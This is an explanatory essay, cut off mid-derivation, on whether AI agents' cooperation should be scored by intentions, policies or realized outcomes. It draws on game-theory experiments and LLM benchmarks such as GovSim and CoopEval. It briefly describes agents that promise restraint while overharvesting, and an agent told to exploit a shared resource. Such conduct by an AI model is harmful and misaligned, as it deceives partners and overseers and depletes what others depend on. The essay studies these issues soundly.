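# Whether AI Cooperation Should Be Judged by Intentions, Policies or Realized Outcomes

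## What a cooperation score can count

A cooperation score is a number that researchers use to measure how cooperative an agent is. In AI research, the agent is usually a program built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, and the score is usually the share of its moves that were cooperative or the payoff that it or its group earned. Luck can lower either number for an agent that was trying to help, for example when a network fault drops a reply or a partner turns out to be hostile, and it can also raise either number for a selfish agent. Anyone who scores agents therefore has to decide whether the score should measure what the agent was trying to do, how it would act across the situations it might meet, or what happened.

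### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Most of these scores come from social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives an example with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would like two caps best. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the other or keep it. Each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, but both would rather swap caps than both keep their own.

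With the payoffs that have become customary, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Researchers usually also require that mutual cooperation beat taking turns at exploiting each other, which it does here because alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5. A player who meets a stranger once has no selfish reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six current language models on one-shot dilemmas in *CoopEval*, and all six defected throughout.

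Repeating the game changes the incentives because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. But the players must not know which round is the last. If they do, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Experimenters avoid this by letting the game continue after each round with some fixed probability.

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game and had every program play every other. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won a second tournament too, against entrants who had seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and opponents can easily work out what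 it will do. Its reputation has slipped since, and it finished fourteenth of fifty in the later tournament that most closely replicated Axelrod's.

Tit-for-tat's main weakness appears when players can make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the partner copies the defection while the player who slipped copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles every round, each exploiting the other in turn, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to defect. If the game lasts long enough, the four possible pairs of moves come up equally often, however rare the mistakes are. Each player then averages (3 + 5 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two players choosing at random would earn the same. Each player also cooperates in only half of the rounds,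 although neither set out to exploit the other.

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors between intended and actual outcomes also damaged cooperation among people when a partner answered strictly in kind. The usual remedy is some generosity. A formula from Per Molander gives the probability with which a player can overlook a defection without rewarding exploitation. It is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which comes to one third when the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The encyclopedia's entry prints 25% for these payoffs, which does not match its own formula. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, likewise found that successful strategies among human players in noisy games were lenient, meaning slow to retaliate, and often forgiving.

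### From motive to result

Several steps separate the reason for an act from what comes of it:

motive → intention → policy → executed action → result

An intention is what an agent is trying to achieve by an action, and a motive is why it wants to achieve that. Two players can both intend mutual cooperation, one because it cares about the other and one because it expects to earn more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* makes a similar distinction between agents that comply with norms to avoid the consequences of a breach and agents that would comply anyway.

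A policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, for what an agent does in every situation it may face. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write it as a function π: O → Δ(A), which takes anything the agent might observe (O) and returns a probability for each action open to it (A). Tit-for-tat and "cooperate nine times in ten, whatever happens" are both policies. The policy does not quite fit in the chain, because an intention belongs to a particular action, while a policy also covers actions the agent never gets the chance to take.

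Terms vary between papers, which can mislead readers. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses "behavioural intention" for a decision rule that maps past interactions to the current move. Such a rule is a policy, and we can know it without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent might follow tit-for-tat to protect a partnership, or because its training data contained many examples of it.

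Chance can affect an agent's behavior at more than one point. A probabilistic policy involves a random draw before the agent acts, and execution noise can then turn the intended action into a different one. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, added execution noise to a repeated prisoner's dilemma by having the computer flip one intended move in eight. They call it accidental defection when a player meant to cooperate, and accidental cooperation when a player meant to defect. Someone who intends to cooperate in every round will still defect in about 12.5% of them, and someone who never intends to cooperate will cooperate equally often.

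Even when an agent executes an action correctly, the result can depend on the other players and on chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating yields 3 if the other player cooperates and 0 if they defect. In the richer games that Leibo and colleagues study, where agents move around a grid and collect apples or hunt prey, the next state can also be random, with probabilities that depend on everyone's actions.

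### What a cooperation rate counts

The commonest score, the cooperation rate, measures the executed action. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) spells out the arithmetic. For agent *i* in round *t*, let y be 1 if the agent's action was to cooperate and 0 if it was to defect. The group's rate in a round is the average of y over all agents, and a single agent's rate is the average of its own y over all rounds:

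Pᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ yᵢ(t), where T is now the number of rounds.

This quantity is a tally of moves, although the paper's name for it, "cooperation propensity", sounds like a disposition. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of tally to compare models with people over 100 rounds.

A count of cooperative moves falls between measuring intentions and measuring results. Unlike with a payoff, a player gets full credit for cooperating with someone who defects in the same round. But accidental defections still count as defections, and over many rounds the count also depends on the partner's behaviour. In a 100-round game without noise, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in every round against an opponent who always cooperates, but only in the first round against one who always defects. Its cooperation rate is 100% in the first game and 1%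 in the second, although its policy is the same in both.

A cooperative move also does not establish a cooperative intention. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that agents too weak at pursuing goals may "cooperate" without any strategic intention, and that the result could falsely reassure an evaluator. For example, an agent that does not understand that it would gain by defecting will score fairly well on this measure.

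### Two dice

*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) separates intention from outcome more cleanly in a small experiment. One player, the Roller, divides four dollars with another, the Responder, by choosing one of two dice and rolling it. Die F (for fair) gives an even split on a roll of 1 to 4 and gives the Roller everything on a 5 or 6, so the chance of an even split is 2/3. Die S (for selfish) reverses these odds, so the chance is 1/3. Both players know the odds for each die.

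The Roller controls only the choice of die, so the choice shows the intention and the roll determines the outcome. Choosing F costs the Roller money, since it leaves them with about $2.67 on average, compared with $3.33 for S. Economists call this a trembling-hand game. Martin and Cushman adapted theirs from a version in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) that had three dice, one each for a selfish, a fair and a generous split.

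Crossing the two choices with the two outcomes gives four cases:

| | Good outcome (even split) | Bad outcome (Roller takes all) |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intention (die F)** | Fairness that succeeds: 2/3 of F rolls | **Accident**: 1/3 of F rolls |
| **Bad intention (die S)** | **Failed attempt**: 1/3 of S rolls | Selfishness that succeeds: 2/3 of S rolls |

When intention and outcome agree, a score can be based on either one. The hard cases are accidents and failed attempts. Cushman and colleagues illustrate them with two brothers who are bad shots. Jon aims at a rival's heart and misses. Matt tries only to frighten the rival by shooting over his shoulder, but kills him. In Massachusetts, Jon could expect roughly five to ten years for attempted murder, while Matt would face a mandatory life sentence for second-degree murder. The dice are a cleaner example because Matt's intention was also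 bad, though much less so than Jon's.

They have limits. The pot is always four dollars, so a fair Roller divides money without creating any, whereas cooperation in a social dilemma makes the group richer. The choice of die also leaves the motive uncertain, since a Roller might pick F in the hope of a reward. Martin and Cushman weakened that incentive in the part of the experiment where Responders could add to or subtract from the Roller's money, by carrying out the Responder's decision only one time in twelve. One choice of die is also weak evidence of a Roller's policy, because a Roller who picks F once may pick it always, half the time, or only when someone is watching.

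### What people want the score for

A firm that needs an AI agent to negotiate with its suppliers may use a cooperation score to choose between candidates. It cares about how the agent will behave in the future, and it can switch to another if it is dissatisfied. Biologists and psychologists use the term "partner choice" for the equivalent decision among people and animals about whether to keep a partner or switch.

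A developer training an agent uses the score to change the agent's behaviour, by rewarding high scores. This resembles partner control, which means rewarding or punishing a partner to change its behaviour. People seem to treat partner control and partner choice separately. Martin and Cushman cite an experiment in which players who had punished a defector later trusted that partner as much as one who had always cooperated, while players who had held back from punishing tended to avoid the defector afterwards. In the dice game, Responders who could leave based their decisions almost entirely on which die their partner had chosen, while those who could only reward or punish also considered the roll.

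Another use is holding someone to account. After an agent has done harm, a court, a regulator or the injured party may want to know what the agent, or the people who built and deployed it, should answer for. This use concerns a particular past event, and Jon and Matt's sentences show how much punishment can depend on the outcome. But the law also considers intention, which, as Rand and colleagues note, separates manslaughter from the various levels of murder.

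The three uses overlap, since the threat of being dropped can make a partner behave better, but a score that works well for one use may not work for the others.

### Three standards

Under the outcome standard, how cooperative an agent is depends entirely on what happened in its actual runs, including the effects of chance and of other agents.

Under the intention standard, an agent is as cooperative as what it was trying to bring about, whatever came of the attempt.

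Under the policy standard, an agent is as cooperative as the rule that determines its actions in every situation it might face, including those it has not yet encountered.

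## The case for judging by realized outcomes

The main argument for the outcome standard is that everyone else has to live with the results. Suppose five companies let AI agents decide how much to fish from a lake they share, and the agents empty it. The companies will have no fish next year, whatever the agents were trying to do. Rating those agents as cooperative would be no use to anyone who depends on the lake.

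Results are also easier to check than intentions. Two people who count the fish left in a lake will usually get the same number, but they would have to infer what an agent intended. With a language model, the most obvious evidence of intent is what the model writes about its own aims, and that is easy to produce. An agent can promise restraint in every round and then take more than its share, which only a check of its catch will reveal.

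The view has a counterpart in consequentialism, which holds that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In the actual-consequence form of the theory, an act is right if none of the alternatives would in fact have turned out better. In the expected-consequence form, an act is right if it had the best prospects given what the agent could know at the time. The two forms can disagree when luck affects the outcome. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, cites a story that Adolf Hitler fell into a river as a child and the son of his family's landlord pulled him out. If the world would have gone better without Hitler, the actual-consequence view implies that the rescue was wrong, although nobody could have known this at the time. A defender of the view can accept this and add that a wrong act need not be blameworthy. Tomasik thinks it plausible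 that such a rescuer deserves praise for trying to do the right thing.

That answer is less comfortable for someone designing a score, because people mostly use scores to decide whom to reward, keep or replace.

### When judging by results works

Tomasik, a consequentialist, treats the choice between judging intentions and judging outcomes as a practical question about which leads people to act better. His model is reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that brought the most reward. He imagines Mariko, whose family fishes for a living. She kills each fish quickly by destroying its brain, which works 99% of the time. In the other 1% she misses, and the fish may suffer more than if she had left it to suffocate. If a success counts as +1, a miss as −1 and suffocation as 0, her method averages 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Someone who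 judged her by the result for each fish would blame her for one in a hundred, but she would still learn to favour the better method.

Learning from outcomes depends on having many trials. Tomasik's counterexample is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which did not end in nuclear war but easily could have. Nobody can rerun it many times to see how often the leaders' choices end in disaster, so the good result is little evidence of whether they chose well. There is also nothing to learn from results when the odds are already known. If heads means that one more chicken suffers on a factory farm and tails spares two, each toss of a fair coin spares half a chicken on average, so a run of heads is no reason to stop tossing.

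Employers face the same choice in performance reviews. Tomasik describes a project that could be worth anything from $100,000 to $300,000 to a company. Paying the employee half of its value gives her every reason to do it well, but her income could then fall anywhere between $50,000 and $150,000. Many people would rather have a certain $90,000, even though the gamble averages $100,000. Paying for effort removes that risk, but effort is harder to observe, and a hard-working employee may still be bad at the job. Most companies therefore use a mixture. Tomasik's advice is to treat results as evidence of ability and then, if the employee turns out to have been merely unlucky, to reward her and keep her on. (By good intentions he means choosing the option with the best expected result, so his contrast is between results and the quality of a decision. Kindness does not come into it.)

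Judging by results seems to suit AI agents well. A developer can run the same game thousands of times, so most tests are much more like Mariko's fish than the missile crisis. The developer also does not need to worry about an agent's preference for a steady income. The exception is rare, severe harm, which may not occur even in a long series of tests.

### What current tests count

Researchers already score agents largely by results, though they disagree about which results to count. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, one of the most widely used tests. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. From a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If the stock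 falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. The two main scores are the number of months the resource lasts, up to twelve, and the share of runs in which it lasts all twelve.

Of the fifteen models in the 2024 study, GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in 53.3% of runs. Several others never got past the first month. Their agents averaged 20 units each, a fifth of the full stock, so together they had taken everything at once. Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to poor foresight, and agents did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. A low score may therefore mean that an agent cannot work out the effects of its catch, rather than that it is greedy.

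The score also reflects the behavior of the whole group. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer, told to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare, to communities of four GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and the average total catch from 66.0 to 34.8, although the other four agents still ran on the same model.

More recent work has kept these measures. *Theory of Scene* (2026) scores GovSim by how long the resource lasts and how much the agents take from it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) applies a similar test to a shared pool of money, which stays near capacity when agents have equal power and collapses sooner when some have more. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) defines cooperation itself as harvesting the resource without depleting it.

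Groups with the same success rate can have very different outcomes. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents in a GovSim fishery vote on laws, including laws that expel members. In the harshest version, five agents need 35 units of fish per round and the lake can eventually supply only 28. A run succeeds if the community lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves, and expulsions do not count against it. Only 2.5% of runs succeeded at first. Turning on extended reasoning raised this to 27.5%, and so did giving the community a treasury of 100 units. But all eleven successful groups in the first case had removed members, while ten of the eleven in the second still had all five. Expulsions are outcomes too, and counting the members left at the end would separate the two cases. Rehm's result is therefore more a reason to avoid relying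 on one number than a reason to reject judging by outcomes.

Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 simulated environments for agents trained by reinforcement learning, instead uses the average reward of the agents under test as its main score. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, mix these agents with unfamiliar players but leave those players' rewards out of the main score. They decided against adding up all players' rewards because in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the total is always zero. The tested agents' average depends heavily on how they treat one another when they are in the majority, but when they are in the minority, an agent that exploits trusting strangers can score well. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring separately how the strangers fare, but only as a secondary check.

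The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, came closer to scoring cooperation itself. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams entered agents that all ran on the same small language model. With partners they had never met, the agents had to haggle over fruit, decide whether to join a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages. An agent's score is the proportion of everyone present who plays jointly cooperative strategies. The organizers therefore don't have to compare one player's welfare with another's, but an agent's score depends on what its partners do. The average was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline. Smith and colleagues also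 had a language model compare the strategy in each team's code with the agent's logs. The two did not always match, and the outcome standard counts only the logs.

### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to find out which arrangements get selfish agents to cooperate. They used four dilemmas:

- A prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player exploits the other.
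- The traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2 and the other earns it minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest another $4 with a partner whose business quadruples the money. The partner decides whether to share the returns.
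- A public goods game, in which three players can contribute to a pot that grows by half and then goes to all three in equal shares. A contributor gets back only half of what they put in.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each had instructions to maximize its own points. In the plain one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and contributed about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

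Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms, illustrated here with the prisoner's dilemma. With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. If both cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, continuing to cooperate yields 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average, while defecting now yields 3 + 4 = 7. With reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players can hand their move to a mediator whose plan they know in advance. The mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. With contracts, players agree to transfer points depending on their moves. If a defector has to give the other player 2 points, exploiting a cooperator yields 3 − 2 =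 1 instead of 2, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, to imitate users switching to whichever model gets higher payoffs. They started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of models with higher payoffs at the expense of the rest. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

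| Mechanism | Average payoff, equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removes the little cooperation there is, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it leads to almost complete cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues were surprised by such large differences between the mechanisms, because they had proved that rational, selfish players can sustain cooperation under every one of them. Their theorem does not rule out bad results, since universal defection also remains stable.

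GPT-5.2 also checked the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification for their actions. The most common were maximizing one's own payoff and playing a strategically stable move. Reciprocity appeared occasionally when the same players met repeatedly, and concern about inequality almost never appeared. The models had been told to maximize their own points, so these findings are weaker evidence about their character than they might seem.

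An individual model's payoff can be a poor guide to how cooperative it is. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" in these games. Claude's score has a wide margin of error, but it rose to 0.80 after selection reduced the share of models that occasionally defected.

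### An agent that looks only at its own rewards

Agents can also use outcomes to judge one another. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built agents that decide whether to cooperate purely from their own past rewards. Such an agent compares its average reward so far with a threshold:

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is its average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. It cooperates above the threshold and otherwise switches to a selfish policy. If the average reward is 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for being exploited, and α is 0.1, the threshold is 2.7.

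Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results for games in which average rewards settle to a steady level over time, wherever play starts. If the partner always cooperates, both players eventually get the full reward for cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's reward below the threshold, the partner's long-run reward can be no higher than it would be under mutual defection. A partner can also restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

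The rule is most useful when the agent cannot see what its partner does. In the game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1, or 3 if they survive to reach the other side. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner, but neither agent can see what the other catches, so neither can judge the other's choices directly. The outcome-based agents still kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped letting defectors exploit them.

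Their second game shows where the rule fails. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the players do best together if neither scores. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the loss to 20 points with a probability of one in ten. The average loss is the same, but a defector may now do no visible damage for some time. They compared their outcome-based agent with one that estimates, as soon as the partner moves, how much the partner stands to gain by not cooperating. In the ordinary game, a partner facing the outcome-based agent did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by defecting. In the risky game, over 1,000 steps, it did 5.7 points worse. With the forward-looking agent, the partner's advantage from cooperating hardly changed, from 2.6 points to 2.5. However, in the risky game the outcome-based agent still did much better when paired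 with a copy of itself than the forward-looking agent did with its own copy.

Peysakhovich and Lerer make the same point with the dice game, where their agent would treat a partner who chose the fair die and rolled badly as a defector. They conclude that agents need to consider both a partner's choices and the results. Judging choices is quicker, but it requires seeing them and forecasting their effects accurately. Judging by results requires neither, but it can take a long time when rewards are very random.

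### Selfish cooperators and confused ones

One objection to the outcome standard is that it gives the same score to an agent that cares about its partner and one that cooperates only out of self-interest. CoopEval would accept this. It calls its approach "morality-agnostic" and seeks cooperation that entirely selfish agents would keep up. Developers can prompt or train models to be kinder, but that works only if users and companies choose to do it, and competition may favour those who don't. In CoopEval's simulation without mechanisms, selection drove out the more cooperative models, including GPT-4o, and left everyone worse off.

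This is a good reason to build mechanisms, but mechanisms change what the score measures. The same six models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism and 0.80 with contracts, so most of the higher figure is due to the contracts. A company that will only use its agent under such contracts may not need to know more. If the agent will sometimes deal with strangers it will never meet again, with nothing to enforce a bargain, the company needs to know whether the agent would still cooperate, and it can't learn that from a high score under contracts.

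The Cooperative AI Foundation also worries that weak agents may cooperate by accident. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with three small models and asked each model questions about the game after every match. Cogito cooperated most often, between 50% and 59% of the time depending on the tournament, but gave the worst answers. Phi-4 gave the best answers and cooperated between 13% and 43% of the time. Tonini and Galke suspect that Cogito was following biases from its training or superficial patterns instead of reasoning about the game. In the simplest tournament, Cogito cooperated 50% of the time, the same rate as a coin toss would give. Tewolde and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4o, which sometimes worked out that one action was always better and then randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable".

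Agents that cooperate by accident do worse when scored by payoffs than by counts of cooperative moves. In CoopEval's plain games, GPT-4o cooperated most and earned least, averaging −0.13, which is worse than if everyone had defected. Anyone judging agents by results must specify which results, since these two common scores put the same model at opposite ends of the ranking. Confusion can also make an agent look uncooperative. In GovSim, agents that cannot foresee the effects of their catch empty the lake and score badly. Testing an agent in both kinds of game and checking, as Tonini and Galke did, that it understands the rules would identify many accidental cooperators without establishing their intentions.

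## The case for judging by intentions

In the dice game, a Roller who chooses the fair die has done everything they can to split the money evenly. If the die lands on 6, an outcome score would rate them the same as a Roller who chose the selfish die and got what they wanted. That seems unfair, because the two made opposite choices.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this argument in 1785, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. He held that only a good will is good without qualification, and that its goodness lies in its willing, not in what it achieves. He wrote that even if bad luck kept such a will from accomplishing anything, it would still shine like a jewel. The argument rests on the control principle, the claim that agents may be morally assessed only for what is within their control.

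Kant, though, would also have considered the motive behind the intention. He describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because an honest reputation is good for business. Kant gives the act no moral worth because the motive is self-interest, whereas the intention standard credits the shopkeeper for intending to charge a fair price. That seems reasonable for a cooperation score, since customers mostly need to know whether the shopkeeper means to charge them fairly. The motive starts to matter to them when it might stop producing that intention, for instance when the shopkeeper is about to retire and no longer needs a reputation.

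Intentions help predict behaviour, so even someone with no interest in moral worth has a reason to consider them. Suppose two suppliers each deliver a month late. One sent the goods on time, but a storm closed the port. The other sold them to a higher bidder and had to find replacements. The buyer lost the same amount both times, but the port will probably be open next month, while another high bidder could turn up at any time. Unlike the delivery dates alone, the second supplier's aims also give the buyer some idea of what to expect in new situations, such as a dispute over a refund.

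### Measuring kindness

Economists have turned the idea that people respond to one another's intentions into a mathematical theory. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, started from evidence that people will give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and that they do less of both as the cost rises. To build this into game theory he needed a measure of kindness, so he compared what a player means to give the other with what the player could have given:

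kindness = (intended amount − fair amount) / (most possible − least possible)

All the amounts are payoffs to the other player, given what the first player expects the other to do. The fair amount is halfway between the most and the least the other could get, excluding options where one player could have gained without the other losing anything. If the first player can't affect the other's payoff, kindness is zero.

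Rabin's measure works for the dice game if we use average payoffs, though his own examples do not involve dice. The fair die gives the Responder $1.33 on average and the selfish die gives $0.67, so the fair amount is $1. Whatever the roll, choosing the fair die has a kindness of (1.33 − 1)/(1.33 − 0.67) = ½, and choosing the selfish die has a kindness of −½.

In Rabin's theory, a player tries to maximize their own payoff plus a term for fairness:

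total = own payoff + (other's kindness) × (1 + own kindness)

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has a kindness of ½ and defecting −½. If both players cooperate, each gets a total of 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75. A player who switched to defecting would get 5 + ½ × ½ = 5.25, so kindness is not enough to keep them cooperating. Dividing the payoffs by ten makes mutual cooperation stable, because cooperating then gives 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 and defecting gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Mutual defection is stable at any stakes, because each player sees the other's defection as unkind and wants to retaliate. The exact numbers mean little, since Rabin did not try to estimate how strongly people weigh fairness against money.

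Cooperation that a player cannot avoid has a kindness of zero in this theory. As Rabin puts it, "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must." Cooperation under some of the contracts in CoopEval also has a kindness of zero. In its prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives them 2 points. Under a contract that makes a defector hand over 2 points, a player who defects against a cooperator also leaves them with 2. The partner gets 2 points either way, so cooperating is not kind, even if the results look good.

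Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended this approach in 2004 to games in which players take turns. Falk and Fischbacher's 2006 theory added a dislike of unequal payoffs, so that results count alongside intentions. These theories make different predictions about luck. If people care only about kindness, they should respond to a generous choice the same way regardless of how luck changes its result, but if they also dislike inequality, luck should change their response.

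### The same wage from different firms

Charness and Levine (2007), in *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this in a simple labour market (described in more detail in their 2004 working paper, *The Road to Hell*). A student playing a firm had $12 and chose to pay a worker either $4 or $8. A coin toss then added $2 to the worker's pay or took $2 away. The worker knew both the firm's choice and the result of the toss, and could spend $1 to raise or lower the firm's earnings by $4, or do nothing. A worker could therefore end up with $6 whether the firm had made the generous choice or the stingy one.

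In this design the generous firm was also poorer, so workers might have rewarded it just to reduce the inequality. Charness and Levine therefore ran a second version in which the firm started with $14 and the coin moved $2 between firm and worker, so a worker with $6 always faced a firm with $8.

| How the worker came to have $6 | Punished the firm | Rewarded the firm |
|---|---|---|
| First version, firm paid $4, good luck | 19% | 10% |
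| First version, firm paid $8, bad luck | 3% | 39% |
| Second version, firm paid $4, good luck | 40% | 2% |
| Second version, firm paid $8, bad luck | 9% | 14% |

In the second version, a worker who cared only about how much each side ended up with would have treated both firms alike. The workers treated them differently, but the groups were small (the last row covers 22 decisions).

Luck still had some effect. When firms in the second version paid $8, 58% of workers rewarded them after good luck, compared with 14% after bad luck. The firm paid for a worker's good luck in this version, so some workers may have been compensating it. After a wage of $4, luck made almost no difference: 40% of workers punished the firm after good luck and 42% after bad. A theory that includes both intentions and payoffs fits these results better than one with intentions alone.

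However, generous firms earned less in the second version, even after the rewards and punishments. Firms that paid $8 earned $7.07 on average, while those that paid $4 earned $8.45. Someone who wanted to train firms to be generous would have needed to reward them more than these workers did.

### When players can see intentions

Workers in this experiment met each firm only once, so they could not benefit from rewarding it. Players who meet repeatedly have more to gain from responding to intentions, because it is worth staying on good terms with a partner who meant to cooperate.

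Rand and colleagues studied this in their repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the computer flipped one intended move in eight. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Some players saw both their partner's intended move and the move the computer carried out. Others saw only the move carried out, and in a third group the computer flipped no moves. Cooperating always took 2 points from the player, and it gave the partner 3 points in some sessions and 8 in others. The table shows how often players cooperated in their last four games, once they had had time to learn.

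| | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Noise, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No noise | 49% | 78% |

Showing players each other's intentions brought cooperation back to about the level it reached without noise. Rand and colleagues estimated that, with intentions visible, about 55% of players in the low-benefit game and 52% in the high-benefit game used strategies that responded to intentions alone. Including players who always cooperated or always defected, and so ignored both intentions and outcomes, raises the estimates to 77% and 69%. Only 4% and 13% responded to outcomes alone. When a partner's last intention and executed move differed, players matched the intention 82% of the time.

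The remaining players, about 19% in each game, considered both intentions and outcomes. In the high-benefit game they were tolerant and retaliated only if the partner had both meant to defect and actually defected, so they forgave an attempted defection that accidentally helped them. Rand and colleagues suggest that players wanted to show they were willing to cooperate when there was so much to gain. In the low-benefit game, about 15% of players were harsher and punished accidental defections. The evidence for this harshness is stronger than the evidence for tolerance. In the high-benefit game, players cooperated after 36% of failed defections and 28% of successful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

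Judging by intentions also scored well. In the low-benefit game with visible intentions, a player who copied the partner's last intention could expect about 5.5 points per game, compared with 4.1 for one who always defected. When intentions were hidden, always defecting scored higher than any other strategy Rand and colleagues considered.

However, the players knew only which move a partner had chosen, not why, so someone who cooperated in order to exploit them later would have looked sincere until then. The experiment is good evidence for judging partners by the move they chose, even when noise changed its execution. This is sometimes easy with an AI agent, because a log may show which move it submitted before a network fault changed it. Finding out the agent's ultimate goal is harder and requires a definition of intention that applies to machines.

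### Was that defection an accident?

Players who could not see intentions seem to have tried to infer them. They used more complicated strategies based on several previous rounds, as if checking whether a defection was part of a pattern. Judgments of intent may also depend on how the noise is described. In a follow-up with 96 people online, Rand and colleagues described the chance of a bad result either as an error or as part of a lottery. On a seven-point scale, people rated the result as less intentional when it was described as an error (2.27) than as part of a lottery (3.33). A company that calls its agent's defections "glitches" could benefit from the same effect.

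Probability theory gives a more consistent way to judge. Let p be the probability that the agent meant to cooperate, before we see its move, and let ε be the probability that noise flips a move. We can see a defection for either of two reasons:

- The agent meant to cooperate and noise flipped the move, with probability pε.
- The agent meant to defect and noise left the move alone, with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε).

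The chance that a defection we have seen was meant as cooperation is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

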